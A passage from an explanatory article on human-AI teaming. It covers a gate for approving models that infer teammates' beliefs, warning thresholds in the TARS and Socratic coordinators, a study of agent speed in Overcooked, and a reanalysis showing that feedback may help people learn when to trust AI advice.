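| Accuracy | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.056 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0 | 2.0 | 0.021 |
| Trying the model out in the team | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

The gate is much better than accuracy, but a full trial is better still on average. In Hanabi, the gate beat a trial of 20 games or fewer but did worse than a trial of 80 or more. It is therefore most useful where trials are scarce or dangerous, as they would be in a burning building.

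The gate also worked on models that were not used to develop it. For the seven classifiers, its average loss was 0.004, compared with 0.479 for the accuracy rule, which rejected them all. The other test used a program that inferred conventions by Bayes' rule and shared its conclusions with the whole team. The accuracy rule approved a clearly harmful deployment of this program in 17 of 20 splits, compared with one for the gate.

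The researchers wrote down 73 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. One failed prediction was that the gate would approve no clearly harmful deployment of the Bayesian program, but it approved one. Another was that a version with three-way interactions would give better estimates in at least 15 of 20 splits. It did so in only 6, because 250 games were too few to measure such interactions well.

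A more important result comes from Hanabi with one life, where the researchers wrongly predicted that shared errors would help. They expected this because a single misreading can end the game, which resembles the lift example. But shared errors still left nobody to save the important cards, and the two effects cancelled out (a net gain of 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.030). A real rescue has both kinds of risk too, so designers probably can't tell from the structure of the task alone whether shared errors will help, and would have to measure it.

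The players and workers whose thinking the models were used to infer were all programs with a fixed hidden rule, and no live human teammates took part. People appear only as observers in existing data: 2,571 labelled images, 2,442 judged emotions in video clips and 6,608 forecast world events. Three people judging the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For emotions and forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. These comparisons mostly combined judgements that people had made separately, so the data can't show what happens when observers talk and act together.

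Their data closest to real interaction come from the board game Diplomacy, in which players judged whether messages from other players were lies. The players judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but would have judged 94.9% correctly by trusting every message. Acting on their suspicions would help only if believing one lie did more harm than six false accusations.

Using the gate with people would be harder. Its second and third steps simulate how the team reacts when the AI is wrong, so with a human teammate they require a simulated human. If that human model is wrong, the estimated harm from the AI's errors will be wrong too. The fourth step requires knowing what people believe, which a designer could arrange in a drill but not in a real emergency.

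### Speaking only when the risk is high enough

An agent can act on some of its beliefs and not others. In another Hanabi test, Beaumaster and Schrater's coordinator held back any hint that depended on a player's convention until it had some evidence about that player. After a single round of observation, teams using this approach scored 0.30 or more, while teams that acted on every belief scored between −0.18 and −0.74.

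For a robot, holding back often means staying silent. *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (Yuening Zhang, 2024) describes a coordinator called TARS that speaks only when the risk of failure exceeds a preset limit. TARS can't see everything its teammates do, so it tracks the probability of each set of beliefs they might have.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the rescuer doesn't know the stairwell is locked. If she doesn't know, there is a 60% chance that she will turn left towards it. If she does know, there is a 10% chance that she will turn left for some other reason. Before she reaches the junction, the risk that she ends up at the locked door by mistake is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. After she turns left, it is

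0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

With a limit of 10%, the robot says nothing before the junction and warns her after the turn.

The limit is another way to express a break-even accuracy. If the benefit of a needed warning is nine times the harm of a needless one, then L is 1/9, and L / (1 + L) is 10%. A designer who sets the limit at 1% assumes that a needless interruption does almost no harm, which is seldom true when the person interrupted is carrying a casualty.

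The beliefs that TARS tracks are about plans. An earlier system, which Zhang and Williams (2023) describe in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, shows how this works when everyone can see everyone else's actions. A robot fetches a mug or a glass, and a person gets coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks that any combination will do. The robot represents two possible sets of rules, one with this restriction and one without, and records which of them each partner believes. It then simulates the next few steps and picks the best action:

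- If the person can go first, the robot waits and fetches the container that matches. It doesn't need to say anything.
- If the robot has to go first, it can explain the rule or announce that it is planning for coffee.
- If the person has already chosen a drink but the robot doesn't know which, it can wait or ask.

A false belief doesn't always need correcting, since the robot can sometimes work around it more cheaply.

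This system does not model limits on how far ahead people plan. It assumes that people take a step only if they believe it can still lead to success. If the rescuer knows the stairwell is locked but hasn't thought that far ahead, the robot will infer that she thinks it is open. The robot would give the same warning in either case, but it would then wrongly expect her to plan well at the next junction.

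Zhang tested TARS in simulation, but a related system has worked with people. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coach that watches for signs that team members are following different plans. The coach learns from recordings of people practising the task, some of which are labelled with each person's intentions. It learns how people behave with each intention, including their mistakes, so it doesn't assume that they plan well. During the task, it uses Bayes' rule to infer each person's current intention. When the intentions don't fit together, it asks the team to pause and suggests a better plan.

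In a randomised trial with two-member teams on two simulated tasks, the coach significantly improved performance with few interruptions, and participants found it helpful and trustworthy. This is some of the best evidence that inferring people's intentions can improve their team's performance. But unlike a robot in a smoke-filled corridor, the coach had no other work to do and could see the whole environment, while each team member saw only part of it.

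### Acting at a speed people can follow

An agent that always chooses the right action can still be a poor teammate if it acts at the wrong moment. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this in Overcooked by changing only an AI agent's speed. The agent had trained only with copies of itself. It acted in every frame of the game in one study, and in another it waited between actions for as long as people typically do.

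The researchers recruited 436 people online. After exclusions, 91 played with the fast agent, 85 with the slowed one, and 124 with each other in pairs. Everyone played 20 rounds. The main score is the number of soups that human-AI teams delivered, divided by the number from human-only or AI-only teams, whichever delivered more. A score above 1 would mean that mixing people and AI was an advantage.

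| | Fast agent | Slowed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI teams compared with the better alternative | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within human-AI teams (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates the benefit. Slowing the agent also slowed the AI-only teams, which were the standard for comparison in the first study, so part of the rise comes from an easier comparison. Mixed teams still did worse than human pairs (p = 0.04). The human pairs may have been a favourable sample, because only 55% of the people recruited for them remained after exclusions, compared with 90% and 78% in the two human-AI studies.

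The change in how teams divided the work is more convincing. With the fast agent, people did more of every kind of task than the agent did, even though it could act far more often. With the slowed agent, the teams split the work, with the agent mostly putting onions in pots and people plating and delivering the soup. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a human partner was unlike any in its training. Training with partners of many different speeds might solve the problem without making the agent slower.

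The agent had no explicit model of people that could have improved between the two studies. For the robot in the damaged building, the right pause after "the stairwell is locked" may matter as much as predicting the rescuer's destination a few points more accurately.

### Giving people a chance to learn

The human partner can improve too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 74 studies of people working with an AI system and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same studies to see whether people had had any chance to learn when to trust the AI. The reanalysis appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

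In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not.

The table shows the average advantage of human-AI teams over the better partner alone, measured in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
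|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Teamwork was clearly worse when the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback on whether the advice was correct. This may be because explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

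The evidence that feedback helps is weaker than the evidence against unchecked explanations. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 results in only four studies, and its interval includes zero. Those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways, though the pattern held when Berger and colleagues accounted for 12 other features one at a time. In three studies with decision-by-decision records, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were only when the task gave them useful clues about when the AI was right. The researchers say only experiments that vary feedback directly can show whether it causes the improvement.

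Nearly all the tasks with feedback involved classifying or predicting something with an AI's advice, such as screening baggage or labelling images, rather than moving around a shared space with a robot. Stefan Herzog, a co-author of the study, warns in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so can't serve as independent feedback on its own advice.

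A rescue team could check the robot's warnings against the floor plan after every drill, which would give the rescuer independent feedback. If she learned to recognise the bad warnings, she would follow fewer of them, and they would do less harm on average. If that average harm fell from three times the benefit of a good warning to the same size as the benefit, the accuracy the robot needs would drop from 75% to 50%, with no change to its model of her.
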